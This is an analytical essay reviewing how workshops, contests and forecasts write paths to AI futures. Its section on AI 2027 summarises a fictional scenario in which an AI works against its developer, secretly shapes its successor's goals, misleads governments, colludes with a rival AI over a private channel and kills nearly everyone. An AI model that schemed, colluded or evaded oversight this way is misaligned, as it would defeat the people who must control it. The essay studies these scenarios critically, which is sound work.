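*Rising Choir* came from a competition run by Existential Hope, a project that collects positive visions of the future. In its imagined future, an AI tool called V.O.I.C.E. gathers the opinions of billions of people and helps them govern themselves directly, on everything from drinking fountains to treaties. There are two humanoid robots for every person, and the world economy is twenty times larger. Reaching that size in 20 years from 2025 would take growth of about 16% a year, roughly the rate the American economy reaches by 2030 in Anthropic's most extreme scenario. Regulation and technical limits have kept AI from becoming AGI.

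RAND staff wrote *The Singularis* to provide a less decentralised alternative. In this world, people enhanced by AI and implants live peacefully beside people who chose not to be enhanced. Everyone works ten hours a week and receives a basic income, and AI systems allocate resources.

The participants split into two groups, one for each scenario. The organisers asked them to imagine that they had written a best-selling book in 2045 about how AI had, to everyone's surprise, made the world flourish. They had an hour to describe the key actions from 2025 to 2030, what happened next, and which surprises helped or hindered. A journalist who covers AI then interviewed a spokesperson from each group as if the book had just come out.

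This put the participants in the position of Dr Leete, who explains the past from inside a successful future, and the journalist in that of Julian West. The Rising Choir group was less complacent than Leete and spent much of its morning disputing the scenario. They doubted that radical decentralisation would produce a tool like V.O.I.C.E., or that such a tool would give enough weight to expert knowledge. They noted that TikTok already shapes opinion, but that a single company runs it. They also said that countries have very different rules about data and speech, and that new technology has not always made workers more productive.

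The Singularis group also disputed parts of its scenario, including the assumption that people would be happy to work so little, but it sketched a route. Patients with chronic diseases or disabilities would ask for AI implants as treatment, and regulators would approve them. The treatments would gradually go beyond repair, until some patients had abilities that no human had before. This is a believable start, because the first patients would have a strong reason to ask and the regulators already exist. But it explains only how enhanced humans would come about. A path to *The Singularis* also has to explain how a society with little paid work would share out its surplus, a question the group raised.

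### The second attempt

Over lunch, staff from the Long Run Institute presented three historical cases. The first covered machines that replaced workers, including the decades when British wages lagged behind output. The second covered technologies such as electricity, which set off stock market bubbles and took a long time to raise productivity. The third covered the American trusts and the reformers who tried to control them in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The groups then had another hour to rework their pathways.

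The afternoon discussions were broader. The Rising Choir group talked about replacing twentieth-century institutions, and about an economic or political shock that might turn people against central authority and towards decentralised alternatives. They recognised that such a shock could also have much worse results. The Singularis group moved on to regulation and investment. They worried that large companies would design licensing rules to suit themselves, and that governments had few technical advisers who didn't work for those companies.

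Lempert and colleagues think the historical cases helped cause this change by giving people examples to reason from and reminding them how different the past was. That is plausible, but there was no comparison group, and the twelve participants might well have moved on after a morning of complaining about a scenario even without the cases. After hearing the cases, the Rising Choir group argued that AI would be less transformational than some people expect, which doesn't fit well with the hope that history would free people's imaginations.

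The organisers acknowledge that they did not formally evaluate the effect of the history. They suggest that future workshops could survey participants before and after, analyse what they say, and give the historical cases to only some of the groups. They also recommend these changes:

- letting participants create their own scenarios, perhaps over two days
- making the scenarios more detailed and supporting them with data
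- inviting a wider range of people, including ordinary citizens and members of marginalised communities.

The first of these matters most. Lempert and colleagues mention an earlier RAND project on road safety whose participants were already committed to ending all traffic deaths in the United States, so they could spend their time on how to do it. In Washington, people had to find a way to a future they had first read about in a two-page description, so it's not surprising that some argued with it.

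The workshop also produced less of a path than its instructions asked for. The proceedings give no dated sequence of events for either scenario, whereas a 2022 worldbuilding contest required year-by-year timelines. In the closing session, participants called for new approaches to antitrust, more technical expertise in government, and more international cooperation. These ideas are reasonable, but participants could have reached all of them by discussing only the situation in 2024.

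### Sixteen experts and the year 2060

In *Entangled AI* (Köves, Feher and colleagues, 2024), participants had more time and wrote their own vision. Sixteen people took part in two one-day workshops in Hungary in the summer of 2022. Seven worked only at universities. The others included AI developers from energy and car companies, a lawyer, a journalist, and people who ran community computing projects. All the participants were white and all but one were men, which the researchers say reflects who develops AI in Hungary.

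The work had four stages:

1. The participants brainstormed for an hour.
2. They spent about five hours building a vision of 2060, moving between small groups and writing short headlines. The researchers combined the results into one text, which the participants revised.
3. On the second day, small groups spent about four hours setting goals for 2060 in four areas and choosing steps for 2050, 2040 and 2025.
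4. The researchers spent another ten hours turning the arguments into a map of causes and effects.

In the vision, people live in self-organised communities and either vote on issues directly or lend their votes to someone they trust. AI is open source and helps meet everyone's basic needs within the limits of the environment, and humans still guide its development.

The article presents the route to this future as a map in which arrows link causes to effects, without dates. One chain starts with openness about how AI works. People who understand AI come to trust it, trust brings political support, and politicians can then pass measures that spread AI or teach people about it. Another chain starts with a decline in profit-seeking, which leads to a fairer distribution of AI's benefits and less overconsumption. Ten arrows lead to individual well-being, which the participants treated as the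 purpose of the system.

The researchers identify several preconditions, including open-source development, human control over where AI is going, public participation, and rewards for useful unpaid work. On the map, these have arrows leading out but none leading in. For example, the map shows what open-source AI would cause, but not what would lead companies to give their models away. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* found similar gaps in visions that people wrote without a workshop.

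The participants also never mentioned EU regulation, although they were all European and the European Commission had proposed its AI Act the year before. The Act was probably the most important AI decision European governments faced before 2025, the first date on the participants' timeline.

Köves and colleagues recommend backcasting to policymakers, partly because it helped the group avoid pessimistic and extreme outcomes. But they had asked participants for an ideal future, so an optimistic answer doesn't show that the method works. The participants' comments at the end are stronger evidence. Although half of them were AI specialists, they noticed that they had hardly talked about technology as such and had spent their time on how society, the economy and ethics fit together.

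### What was left years later

In a 2011 study, Quist and colleagues examined three Dutch backcasting projects five to ten years after they took place to see whether they had changed anything. One had worked backward from a future in which new protein foods replaced much of the meat in people's diets. The researchers found that backcasting could lead to substantial new research and other projects, but did not do so automatically. The work that survived was mostly in *niches*, small protected areas where people can try things out, and had not transformed whole industries. It helped if somebody influential kept promoting the vision and if organisations gave it money and protection.

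This evidence is encouraging but limited. Three projects is a very small sample, and the people who started the later research might have done so without a workshop. The pace is also a problem for AI, because a ten-year check on the RAND workshop would come in 2034, a year before Marta's waypoint is due.

The Hungarian study is easier to check, because its first deadline, 2025, has already passed. *Artifical intelligence serving the future* (Köves, Vicsek and colleagues, 2023) describes the panel's aim as partly to find the steps that would make the desired future real. Someone could now check which of the steps for 2025 happened, and whether anyone on the panel helped bring them about.

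### Where the chains break

Backcasting often produces steps without specifying who should take them. The Hungarian participants mostly agreed that the dominance of profit must decline, but a minister cannot enact a decline in profit-seeking. In *There is a chance to a perfect future* (Corvinus University of Budapest, 2024), Köves says the ideal future is possible "if stakeholders do not give up controlling and regulating AI". The stakeholders might be a ministry in Budapest, the European Parliament or a company's shareholders, and each would have to do something different. Writers can usually fix such a step by naming a body that already has the legal power to take it. If no such body exists, creating one becomes an earlier step.

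Opponents tend to be missing too, partly because organisers invite people to imagine a future they would like, and those who would lose from it have less reason to come. The Washington route to enhanced humans includes patients and regulators, but no health insurer that refuses to pay. It would help to give one participant the job of trying to stop each step, with a realistic legal budget.

Some backcasting chains never reach the present. A group that works backward from 2045 and runs out of time at 2030 has done the most enjoyable part but skipped the years closest to now, including the next election. A step such as "a more flexible regulatory system" has the same problem even without a date, because nobody can start on it next month. In the dividend example, the earliest step is a question from committee staff to the Treasury. That step is dull, but it needs no new law and hardly any money.

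A chain can also depend on outside conditions that the group hasn't noticed. A project at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, offers one way to deal with this. For *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence*, Kyosovska, Mizsei and colleagues (2025) had 21 experts develop two futures for 2045. In one, the world is coordinated, markets lead and automation is extremely fast, while in the other, the world is fragmented, governments lead and innovation is slower and more human-centred. Kyosovska and Crichton-Miller (2026) explain that the project worked backward from the constraints of these futures to the policies Europe would need.

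Some of Marta's steps would work in only one of the same two worlds. In the fragmented world, Washington and Beijing could hardly inspect each other's data centres, so a path that relies on inspections needs a substitute. In either world, the Treasury could work out how to measure computing power.

Forecasting forward over the same period is a useful check on backcasting. The futurist Hines and his team worked back from scenarios of 2090 to 2060, and from there to 2035. They then forecast from 2035 to 2060 and compared the results for plausibility. If the two versions of 2060 are very different, some step in the backward path was probably wishful thinking. In the dividend example, forecasting from 2027 shows a weakness in the first step, because the Treasury may well set the committee's question aside until insurers start dismissing people in 2028.

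## Writing a timeline year by year: the 2022 worldbuilding contest

Backcasting groups often run out of time before they work back to next year. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks and benefits of powerful technologies, ran a contest in which entrants lost marks for skipping years. They had to invent a good world with AGI in 2045 and write a timeline starting in 2022. Every year needed at least two events and one data point, such as a change in GDP or life expectancy. Covering fewer than ten years disqualified an entry.

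The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page lists 20 finalists from a field of 144 teams in 44 countries, who competed for up to $100,000. Entrants ranged from individuals with a blog to professionals. The Millennium Project's *2045 World Build Contest* (2022) lists five experts from that futures research network, including both co-founders, as authors of its entry. Besides the timeline, each entry needed two short stories set in 2045, a piece of art, music or video, and brief answers to questions such as how the world had avoided an AI arms race.

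These few entries can't represent all 144, but they show that an author can fill in every year and still leave out most of the transition.

### Peace as a ground rule

The organisers decided much of what 2045 would look like in advance. AGI has existed for at least five years and is transforming the world sector by sector. The US, the EU and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising. There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the future looks bright.

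The Future of Life Institute said in a note added to its launch post in January 2022 that these assumptions should push entrants to work out how people might avoid power upsets, wars and catastrophes as AGI arrives. Anthony Aguirre, one of the organisers, conceded in the Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) that there was "a little bit of tension" between such a powerful technology and such a familiar world, and said that resolving it was part of the entrants' job.

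Several commenters on the launch post thought the rules contradicted each other. They expected superintelligence to follow AGI within a few years, and didn't believe that today's balance of power would survive it. An organiser replied that a rapid takeoff wasn't guaranteed, and that the aim was a scenario that was interesting "but not too interesting".

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a better objection, because it applies at any speed. He imagined asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. They would write about a virus that spread less easily than the real one and masks that worked better, and a government that planned around those stories would choose bad policies. He expected entrants to do the same with AI, for instance by making it easy to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and he called this playing on "easy mode". He objected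 to stories that relied on lucky facts nobody can change, but not to stories that relied on very difficult actions, since readers could still attempt those.

An organiser agreed that good outcomes are more interesting when they result from people's actions rather than luck, and promised to consider changing the rules. The organisers' reason for the rules still held for the written questions, where entrants had to explain how the peace had lasted. But the timeline required only events and numbers. An entrant could list all 48 events, which were almost certain not to all come true, without showing that any of them caused another.

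Some winners admitted that their entries made change look easier than it is. Jackson Wagner and two colleagues won a second prize for a world in which governments adopt prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices reflect what bettors expect. In a comment on the launch post, Wagner said that he had made adopting such institutions sound "effortless and inevitable", although he thought it unlikely.

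The contest's winner had evidently thought about what could go wrong, but he left the worst risks out of his entry because he thought it irresponsible to discuss them in something written for the public. He put them in a separate appendix. In a comment on Wagner's *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, he said the appendix examined his proposals "in brighter and harsher light".

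### David Wood's 48 events

The London futurist David Wood published his whole timeline on his blog as *A year-by-year timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022). Its early years include several disasters. In 2023, fake news spread with the help of AI sets off riots that kill more than 10,000 people. In 2024, an offshoot of ISIS releases an engineered virus, and in 2025, floods and storms kill tens of thousands in North America and Europe.

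However, almost every disaster leads to a reform in the same sentence or the next. The riots increase interest in the "Singularity Principles" for powerful technologies, which Wood himself had published in 2021. The storms produce a new determination to act on climate change. Only one reform clearly fails. After a cyberwar between Iran and Israel in 2024, countries commit to preventing another, but one breaks out over Taiwan in 2028, and they commit again, "more seriously than before".

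The 17 years after 2028 have hardly any conflict. The only protesters who appear are a small group chanting "120 is enough for anyone" at the birthday party of the first person to reach 125. By 2045, violence kills 59 people a year worldwide, down from 590,000 in 2022.

Job loss appears only in the data points. The share of working-age Americans who neither have a job nor want one is 38% in 2024, 58% in 2033 and 96% in 2040. With about 270 million Americans aged 16 or over, more than 50 million people would leave work in nine years and another 100 million in the following seven. None of the 48 events is a layoff, a strike or a town running out of money to pay its teachers. South Korea tries out a basic income in 2024, and other countries follow with dividends, but Wood doesn't say when Americans get one. Readers couldn't tell from these percentages whether Marta had retired, been ruined financially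 or gone on holiday.

The spread of democracy is an even bigger change, and Wood's events leave most of it out. The share of people who live in full democracies rises from 9.2% in 2027 to 35.7% in 2032, an increase of more than two billion people in five years. Russia's turn to democracy in 2026 explains little of this, because Russia has less than 2% of the world's population. By 2041 the share is 100%, so China must have become a full democracy too, but none of the events mentions China.

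The timeline also doesn't show how AGI is created. In 2034, 90 democracies agree to enforce the Singularity Principles so that nobody creates a dangerous AGI by accident. In 2036, the last prominent sceptic, a philosophy professor, accepts that AGI exists. Readers don't learn who built it, in which country, or whether anyone tried to stop them. Two years later, it has improved itself far beyond human comprehension, and only 0.1% of people oppose it. Wood's companion post, *Timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022), describes making AGI safe as one of the "most momentous and challenging" projects in history, yet the timeline covers the decisive agreement in one sentence.

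### The Cambridge entry and *Hall of Mirrors*

Seven Cambridge researchers won another second prize. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) summarises their world, in which AGI has existed for five years by 2045, the minimum the rules allowed. Funding for AI safety research rises enormously from the late 2020s, which lets people begin building AGI safely. A supercomputer under an unclaimed part of Antarctica then directs a network of AI systems that help run countries, hospitals and schools.

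John Burden and Henry Shevlin, who co-wrote the timeline, explained its politics in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast. Trading blocs in Europe, South America and Africa turn into closer federations. Some countries bring the AI network into their governments, and others join after seeing how useful it is. When the timeline ends, countries are about to vote on whether to merge into one. This is a better ending than Wood's 100%, because the voters could still say no.

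The interview also covers who might lose. Dictators would lose their unchecked power, and leading countries would lose their rank. Technology companies would ask why they couldn't build their own AGI, and the authors think people would have to handle this with "proper outreach". That seems far too mild, because a company that had just lost the right to sell the most valuable product ever made would lobby heavily in Brussels.

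A United Nations agency makes sure that the network respects the values of many cultures, but an AI system created that agency after the network was already running. This is worrying, as it would be if a bank opened and then founded its own regulator. The entry would need to explain why governments accepted this and what protected people before the agency existed.

In *Hall of Mirrors*, which won a third prize, AGI exists but stays at a distance from practical life, while narrower AI systems transform everything, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. Inequality persists, and people live in separate media bubbles with irreconcilable views. The entry is unusual in including lasting problems in a hopeful world, but by keeping AGI at a distance it also avoids much of what the ground rules were meant to make people think about.

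Wagner read the other finalists' entries and was surprised by how gloomy many were. He said the gloom was mostly about giant corporations and the climate, and that many entrants didn't seem to realise that controlling AGI would be hard. This is only one competitor's impression, though he read more entries than are described here.

### The first five years compared with events

Wood submitted his timeline on 11 April 2022, so anyone can now compare its first ten entries with what happened. The contest asked for plausible worlds, not predictions, so a wrong entry doesn't mean he did the task badly.

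| Year | Wood's entry | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Midterm elections leave the US government deadlocked, and people want more constructive politics | Each party won one chamber of Congress, and within a year the House had removed its own Speaker |
| 2022 | A major stablecoin collapses, with wide repercussions | TerraUSD collapsed in May, and several crypto firms failed later that year |
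| 2023 | Riots over AI-driven fake news kill more than 10,000 | No riots on this scale |
| 2023 | The G7 becomes a group of 16 democracies | It remained the G7 |
| 2024 | South Korea starts a nationwide trial of basic income | South Korea chose a few rural counties for a trial to start in 2026 |
| 2024 | Terrorists release an engineered virus; Iran and Israel fight a cyberwar | No such virus; Iran and Israel fired missiles at each other, and fought a war in June 2025 |
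| 2025 | Storms and floods kill tens of thousands in North America and Europe; scientists rush through a major geoengineering trial | Storms and floods there killed far fewer people, and no such trial took place |
| 2025 | The US gets a Secretary for the Future, and more states adopt ranked-choice voting | No such post; voters in four western states had rejected ranked-choice voting in 2024 |
| 2026 | A song created by AI tops the charts | One topped an American country download chart in November 2025 |
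| 2026 | Public opposition brings down Russia's president | He had won an official 87% of the vote in 2024, with no serious opponent |

The stablecoin entry is impressive, because TerraUSD collapsed four weeks after Wood submitted it. The deadlock and the song are reasonable hits too, although a divided Congress was easy to guess. That makes about three hits out of ten.

His data points were more accurate. He put greenhouse gas emissions at a record 59 billion tonnes in 2026, and the United Nations estimated that they were 57.7 billion in 2024 and rising. He put the share of Americans outside the workforce in 2024 at 38%, close to the official 37% for everyone aged 16 or over. These numbers change slowly, so extending the trend works well for a few years.

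Most of the misses are new institutions or sudden agreements. The crises that did happen show that reform after a disaster can be slow or unreliable. Congress took three years to pass a law on stablecoins after TerraUSD crashed. Iran and Israel went on to a larger war after exchanging missiles in 2024, rather than committing to prevent a recurrence.

Wood seems to have expected AI to progress too slowly. ChatGPT came out less than eight months after he submitted his entry, and by 2025 chatbots could pass short versions of the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He dates a convincing pass to 2033, though he means a stricter test, in which the machine has to convince the harshest critics. His timeline includes no AI companies, whereas by late 2026 developers were pausing training runs and calling for limits on their own products. One timeline can't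 show that other writers share his errors, but if they do, their paths will have governments prepared too early and capable machines arriving too late. Those paths will then leave out the years when people like Marta have lost their jobs and nobody has passed a law to help them.

The rule against major wars had trouble even sooner. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, seven weeks before the contest closed.

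### What a better brief would ask for

Later contests have mostly asked for something other than a timeline. The Future of Life Institute's Superintelligence Imagined contest offered five prizes of $10,000 for creative educational material about superintelligence and its risks. The Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding* podcast, introducing the winners of another contest about 2045, says that detailed worlds should prompt people to ask what they can do now. For its 2026 challenge, Existential Hope told entrants that it wanted worlds close enough to the present that "you could trace a path there". That test is sensible, but a judge could pass an entry that includes no dates and describes no opposition.

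A contest that wanted a transition path could keep the 2022 format and change what counts as an entry. Twelve events with causes would be more useful than 48 without them, and these rules would catch most of the gaps described above:

1. **Required setbacks.** In every five-year period, at least one step fails or a crisis goes unanswered, and people live with the result for a stated time. A reform in the same sentence doesn't count.
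2. **Named opponents.** Each large change names the organisation that stands to lose most and says what it does about it, on the assumption that its lawyers are competent.
3. **Stated probabilities.** Authors give each event a probability, assuming that the earlier events have happened, and give another for the whole timeline. If Wood had put 30% on each of his first ten entries, three hits would have been exactly what he expected. Without numbers, nobody can tell whether he was being modest or overconfident.
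4. **A branch where a step fails.** Authors pick the step that most of the later ones depend on, and describe the five years that follow if it doesn't happen.
5. **Explained numbers.** If a data point changes sharply, an event has to say why. This rule would have forced Wood to write about China.
6. **A private annex.** Entrants can describe dangers to the judges that they don't want to publish, as the 2022 winner might have preferred to do.

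Under these rules, one entry in Marta's story might look like this:

*2033. After a bank failure and an election about little else, the Senate passes the national dividend by two votes. Two AI companies, which will pay most of the levy behind it, sue within a week. Probability, given everything up to 2032: 30%. If the bill fails, eleven states start smaller dividends of their own. Ohio isn't one of them, and Marta moves back in with her parents.*

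## Working forward from the present: forecasts and fiction about the transition

Entrants in the 2022 contest knew from the start that their story had to reach a good 2045. Scenario forecasters instead start from the present and leave the ending open. They extend the trends they can measure, write the next few months, and then treat those months as fact while they write the following ones. If they can't decide between two continuations that lead to very different outcomes, they can write both.

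Suppose someone wrote Marta's story forward from the present. Once her insurer has dismissed two thirds of her department in 2028, the writer has to ask what everyone would do next, rather than how to get her a dividend by 2033. Ohio's legislators might require a human to sign every refused claim. The insurer would then rehire some of its staff, and the pressure for a dividend might fade. A writer who already wanted Marta to end up in the school garden would be tempted to leave those legislators out.

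### A history of 2026, written in 2021

Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, complained that authors usually choose an ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas reality "proceeds from past to future". He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued this way to 2026. Several times he kept an event he found implausible because he couldn't think of a better one and needed to move on.

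In Kokotajlo's story, chatbots are fun but erratic in 2022, and by 2023 the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. By 2025 developers care less about making models bigger than about letting them work longer before they answer. AI assistants do not become useful until 2026. He wrote this more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and most of it is close to what happened.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, with him to look for mistakes. He had expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but almost all of them were late. He had also expected AI developers to produce capable agents by training language models on games such as *Diplomacy*, but they used maths, coding and web research problems instead. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds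 that American limits on chip exports to China came in 2022, not in 2024 as he had predicted.

The story was most wrong about society. In its version of 2026, AI propaganda and censorship have split the internet into four territories, belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had basically got this wrong, though he thinks nobody outside the platforms has good data on how much AI influences opinion. The story also mentions Kamala Harris's election in passing.

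David Wood's contest timeline, which he submitted eight months later, was right and wrong about similar kinds of things. Both men did well when they extended a trend and badly when they predicted how the public or its institutions would respond. Kokotajlo's record looks much better partly because he wrote mostly about the technology.

Kokotajlo's later comment under *What 2026 looks like* suggests why he "chickened out" of going past 2026. AI systems took over in his unfinished draft of 2027, and he found this "difficult and confusing" to write. He also worried about having stopped there, because he suspected that many readers who thought AGI was at least twenty years away had found the story about right without noticing that it ended a year before disaster. If so, a path that stops early can mislead people even if every year in it is accurate.

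### AI 2027, up to the vote

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, used the same method with a team of five. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. They discarded the story and started again many times before they had a version they found plausible. The table shows how some of the main events set up later ones.

| Period | What happens | What it leads to |
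|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain, an invented American company, trains Agent-1, which is especially good at AI research | By early 2026 the company improves its algorithms 50% faster |
| Mid-2026 | China begins to pool its AI research around one company | The pool has fewer chips and weaker models, so its spies plan a theft |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 triples the speed of algorithmic progress, and OpenBrain doesn't release it | Very few outsiders know what the best AI can do |
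| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | Slowing down starts to look like losing a race |
| September 2027 | OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company | The team asks to stop using it |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times* | The government joins a committee that oversees OpenBrain |

So much happens in the story's 2027 because AI speeds up research. With Agent-1's help, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, so a year's worth takes eight months. With Agent-2, it takes four months. Agent-4 speeds up research about seventyfold, which would cut the time to five days, at least until the easy discoveries run out.

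The committee then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits. In one version it votes 6–4 to continue, and in the other 6–4 to slow down, so two members' votes decide the future of humanity. This is a much better fork than most visions offer, because readers can see who has to decide and what each side would argue. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and the Chinese company is two months behind. But the committee votes only because somebody caught Agent-4, and in a footnote Kokotajlo and colleagues call it "very plausible" that nobody would catch it.

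### The years after the vote

If the committee continues, Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. China is badly frightened and offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the US president turns them down. By early 2028 most senior officials in Washington rely on Agent-5 for advice. Agent-5 then persuades the US military that China is building terrible weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument about the US in Beijing. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace both systems with a shared one, but the deal is really between the AIs. In mid-2030 the shared system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, because people are in the way of its factories. The last paragraph describes 2035.

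In the slowdown, OpenBrain cuts the private channel that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate and brings in dozens of outside researchers. It catches the copies contradicting each other, shuts them down, and then builds a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. To protect the American lead, the president uses emergency powers to merge the other leading US developers' projects into OpenBrain. By 2030 people have safe superintelligence, China has become a democracy, and rockets are leaving to settle the solar system.

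Both endings cover the last months of 2027 in detail, then give each later year roughly one chapter. Both include little about people who lose their jobs. By October 2027, AI does a quarter of the remote work that existed in 2024, yet unemployment has risen by only one percentage point. In the race ending, mass job loss arrives in 2028, and Agent-5 manages it so well that people "are happy to be replaced". By 2029 almost everyone has a luxurious basic income. Marta would get her money four years earlier than in her own story, but she would die in 2030. In the slowdown ending, Congress sends displaced workers a few payments like the ones it sent during COVID.

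These gaps are easier to excuse in a forecast about control of AI than in a promise of abundance, but the forecast still doesn't explain how a county would pay its teachers in 2028.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race first, without aiming at any particular ending. They added the slowdown because they wanted to show a more hopeful one, so it is partly the kind of backward story that Kokotajlo had complained about in 2021. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, on the website of a research institute that expects superintelligence to be extremely dangerous, calls the race the only realistic path and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown. It says in the authors' defence that they didn't mean the slowdown to be realistic. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* also tells readers that the scenario is not a recommendation and that its goal is predictive accuracy. (The group published a recommended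 path, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026, which Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised as a verified slowdown.)

### How the forecast has held up

In February 2026 Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, compared its 2025 predictions with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed they had described.

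| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| AI solves 85% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5%, up from 72% when they made the prediction |
| The leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | The top American companies were 0–2 months apart |

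They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule, including the arrival of agents that were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. They admitted that some of these predictions were easy to make because they were already true in April 2025.

The story's explosive year, 2027, runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, the same events would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

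The average depends a lot on how they calculated it. They averaged over categories because 7 of their 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally would have given 75%, or a median of 84%. The result on the coding test depends even more on which score is used. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, credits a new model with 82% at the end of September and calls this remarkably close to the forecast. Developers often publish a second, higher score, for which the model submits the best of several attempts, and that probably explains most of the difference. AI had made about a fifth of the predicted gain by the summer on the stricter score, and about three quarters by the autumn on the looser one.

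Another outside review, *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, found that progress was slower than the scenario predicted. A member of the AI 2027 team replied that the team's median dates were by then roughly 2028 to 2033, and that they were working on a scenario with a longer timeline. The reply is honest, but it makes the forecast harder to refute, because the team can respond to slow progress by moving the dates back without changing the events. The team openly describes this as its method. It checks whether events are "roughly on track" or going somewhere else entirely, and adjusts the speed only if the story still fits.

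The plot depends most on *uplift*, meaning how much AI speeds up the people who build AI, and this is also one of the hardest numbers to measure. In a randomised trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers took longer when allowed to use AI tools from early 2025. In a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that uplift at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally thought it was at the start of the scenario. A reply from AI Futures Project explains that their starting estimate was too high because they published before the METR trial came out. The team nevertheless gave uplift the most weight in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), because it is clearer what level of uplift would amount to full automation of coding.

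A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* argued that test scores and revenue are easy to grade, but nobody can grade the claim that a model secretly has the wrong goals until something goes badly wrong. In the story, whether everyone dies depends on the model's goals, so accurate revenue forecasts only weakly support the ending.

Sceptics have made forecasts too. In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a blogger who thought AI 2027 was "way off" predicted that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself. With a year to go, the first prediction already looks doubtful after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Whether the second holds depends on what counts as meaningful self-improvement.

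More encouragingly, AI companies also considered slowing down earlier than the scenario predicted. OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional company, doesn't consider it until its safety team raises the alarm in September 2027, and the government gets involved only after a leak. By the end of 2026, OpenAI had already publicly paused some of its training, and Anthropic had postponed a training run and was asking Congress to limit how fast AI is developed. These steps may not be enough, but they are another case in which a careful forecaster was more accurate about machines than about institutions.

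### Five futures from a grid

A government that prepared only for the scenario in AI 2027 could be unprepared for a slower or less dramatic future. Some planners therefore write several scenarios. They list the most important uncertainties, give each a few possible outcomes, and combine the outcomes into a grid.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published five scenarios in July 2025. Its staff narrowed 25 factors to nine, each phrased as a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, and another is whether at least 20 countries, including the US and China, have a binding safety agreement. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers.

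The staff then discarded combinations that they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They describe four of their rules:

- There is no arms race between the US and China unless AI can speed up AI research.
- Without that ability, it doesn't much matter whether anyone has solved the problem of giving AI the right goals.
- One developer can't be a year ahead of everyone while the US is barely ahead of China, unless a treaty coordinates development.
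- If anyone can download a powerful model, somebody misuses it on a large scale.

These rules still leave 210 combinations, so the staff must have relied mostly on judgement when they grouped similar futures into five scenarios. They say they adopted the last rule because it was useful, not because the alternative was unlikely. This is a sensible way to warn ministers about misuse, but a reader who sees no scenario where powerful open models turn out fine could easily conclude that experts had ruled that outcome out.

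None of the nine questions is about job loss. The staff had considered a rise of at least five percentage points in American unemployment, but classed it as a consequence because it depends largely on how well AI can work without supervision. Layoffs may well depend on that, but Marta's income during the five years after her layoff depends on Congress, and it could be very different in two futures with the same nine answers.

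The British government used a similar method. According to Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), officials consulted more than 70 experts for a first set in 2023. Five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each gave 32 combinations. The officials tested the outcomes against each other and cut the list to 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 update, officials made job loss a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI:

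| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Losses in certain sectors and roles |
| Open Frontier | The same | Considerable losses |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | Many new roles, with humans still checking most work |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Widespread losses, while most profits go abroad |
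| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Widespread losses |

The pairs of scenarios are the most useful part. AI is equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but the first is a boom, while the second leaves Britain with dismissed workers and little of the profit to tax. A treasury official could use the second to ask how Britain would fund unemployment benefits.

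The scenarios deliberately leave out any response by the British government so that departments can test their own policies against them. This is reasonable for a test, but it means the scenarios can't be complete transition paths for Britain, because they omit the most important British decisions. Officials also don't say how likely each scenario is. They say that the real future could move from one scenario into another, but users have to work out what would cause such a move.

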